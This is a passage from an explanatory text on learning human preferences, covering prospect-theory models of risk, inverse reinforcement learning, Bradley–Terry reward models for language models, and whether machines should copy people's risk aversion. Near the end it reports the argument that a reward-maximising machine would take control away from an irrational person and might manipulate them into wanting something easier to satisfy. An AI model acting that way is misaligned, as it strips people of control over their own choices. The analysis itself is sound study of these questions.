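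A test with separate data is more convincing. Seventeen people played two maze games with uncertain rewards, and Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to one game and tested them on the other. The prospect-theory model again predicted better. But in this test, 12 of the 17 gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 points on average. The observer therefore can't describe people simply as risk-averse, since they may be cautious when success is fairly unlikely and still gamble when it is very unlikely.

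Better predictions also made the robot more useful. In the laboratory, people built the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that used the softmax model predicted they would build the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup they wanted. With the prospect-theory model, ten participants finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. The study shows that modelling risk helps a machine anticipate people. It doesn't test whether modelling risk also helps it learn what they want, because the robot knew the points for each tower in advance.

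The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where the inferred reward reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommending routes suits IRL because the road network changes slowly and a turn nearly always leads where the map indicates, so many rewards that fit past trips will also recommend similar routes in future. The 16–24% improvement in route quality is good evidence that inferred rewards are useful at scale, but weaker evidence about what travellers value, since a driver who takes a familiar road out of habit looks the same as one who likes the scenery.

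### Comparisons used to train language models

Developers of language models often learn preferences from comparisons instead of actions. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network that gives each answer a score r, and train the language model to write answers with high scores. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

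probability of preferring A to B = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

The Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparisons is the softmax policy for two options with β set to 1, and T-REX applied the same formula to ranked demonstrations. Comparisons avoid some of the difficulties of observing behaviour. The observer doesn't need to know the person's discount factor or how one state leads to the next, and with only two options at a time, the model can't count similar options twice. Comparisons can't identify a constant added to every score for a prompt, but that constant doesn't affect which answer is best.

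The problem of scale remains. If 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is 1 unit higher, whether A is much better and the annotators were careless or A is only slightly better and they were careful. The scale matters because developers usually also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so larger score differences have a stronger effect on training. Suppose annotators of programming answers have a β of 2 and annotators of poems have a β of 0.5. The same difference in quality then produces a score difference four times as large for programming, so training will push harder for good programs than for good poems.

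Mixing annotators with different values of β also distorts the scores. Suppose half of those judging each pair have a β of 2 and the other half a β of 0.5. For a quality difference of 1, about 75% prefer the better answer, and the inferred difference is 1.11. For a quality difference of 3, about 91% prefer the better answer, and the inferred difference is 2.28. The second difference is three times as large as the first but appears only about twice as large. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

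Annotators may also have different needs that the data don't record, a problem known as hidden context. Suppose answer A to a medical question is short, and answer B adds a warning about side effects. For 60% of readers, the short answer is better by 2 units. For the other 40%, who take a drug that interacts with the treatment, the warning makes B better by 5 units. If everyone has a β of 1, then

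0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 0.7% = 53%

of comparisons favour the short answer, so the reward model gives it the higher score. Yet the answer with the warning is better by 0.8 units on average, if we can compare units between people. Each comparison counts as one vote, however much the reader has at stake. Recording who needs the warning would let the developers give each group the answer that suits it.

Annotators' attitudes to risk also affect the scores. Suppose a confident answer has a 90% chance of being right, and is worth 1 if right and −5 if wrong, so its average value is 0.4. A hedged answer is always worth 0.3. An annotator who prefers the hedged answer may dislike risk, think errors are worse than −5, or believe the confident answer is wrong more than 10% of the time. The reward model records only that the hedged answer is better. A language model trained on this score will learn to hedge,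 including on questions where the annotator would have wanted a direct answer if they had known the true odds.

Like any softmax model, Bradley–Terry gives higher scores to whatever people choose more often. If annotators regularly prefer polished answers with errors they haven't noticed, the reward model will favour such answers. A similar effect occurred with demonstrations in Kim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where a maximum-entropy method favoured wrong tool names.

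### Should a machine copy a person's risk aversion?

A machine that only predicts people's behaviour should model their attitude to risk as accurately as it can, as the robot with the cups did, but one that chooses on someone's behalf also has to decide whether to apply that attitude to its choices.

The table applies this to the driver who chooses once between staying far, at a cost of 1, and staying near. An emergency has a cost of 2.5 for this driver, who minimises CVaR at 50%, which doubles the weight on braking.

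| What the machine does | Emergency cost it uses | Weight on braking | Drops back when the chance of braking exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the driver | 2.5 | Doubled | 20% |
| Corrects for risk aversion | 2.5 | True chance | 40% |
| Mistakes risk aversion for a higher cost | 5 | True chance | 20% |
| Counts risk aversion twice | 5 | Doubled | 10% |

The last row describes a likely mistake, in which one team infers costs from behaviour by assuming people are risk-neutral, and another team then adds a safety margin. The third machine behaves like the first in these choices, but if the leader were certain to brake and dropping back had a cost of 3, the machine would drop back and the driver wouldn't.

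Whether a machine should copy or correct a person's caution depends first on its cause. If a person avoids a gamble because losing would mean missing the rent, the caution reflects what the outcomes are worth to them, and the machine should copy it. If they avoid it because they have the odds wrong, the machine serves them better by using the right odds. Lapses shouldn't count as preferences. The difficult case is a person who knows the odds and still gives bad outcomes extra weight.

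Researchers disagree about whether risk aversion is a bias or a preference. Shah and colleagues list it among people's systematic biases, together with short-sightedness, while most economists treat it as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where many people's answers contradict expected utility theory. The participants also disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, classifying risk aversion as a bias or a preference is a normative assumption, so more data on behaviour can't settle it.

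Even someone who fully endorses their own caution may not want a machine to apply it to every small decision. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 choices for the person in the earlier example, who turns down a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $110. If it copies the refusal each time, it gives up an average total gain of $5,000. Accepting every flip would leave the person with a net loss only about 7% of the time. Even if they count a net loss double, accepting every flip is still worth about $4,900 to them. The machine should therefore apply the person's attitude to the combined result, unless each loss hurts separately when it happens.

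Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine designed only to maximise an irrational person's reward would take control away from them, because the person's choices fall short of the best policy. If it could also influence the person's behaviour, it might gain by making them pursue something easier to satisfy, as long as it assigned a small probability to this being what they really wanted. An observer who wrongly treats caution as an error gives the machine a reason to override choices that were right for the person.

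The machine can avoid some of this by telling the person the odds and likely results, then letting them choose again. This also helps to separate mistaken beliefs from a real dislike of risk. But Slovic and Tversky's participants changed their minds in response to an argument, so what the person chooses may depend on how the machine explains the choice.

A person's own attitude to risk should also count for less when someone else bears the risk. A driver who enjoys tailgating may accept the danger to themselves, but the passengers and the driver in front have not agreed to it, and a machine that learned only from the driver's behaviour would have no information about what those people prefer.
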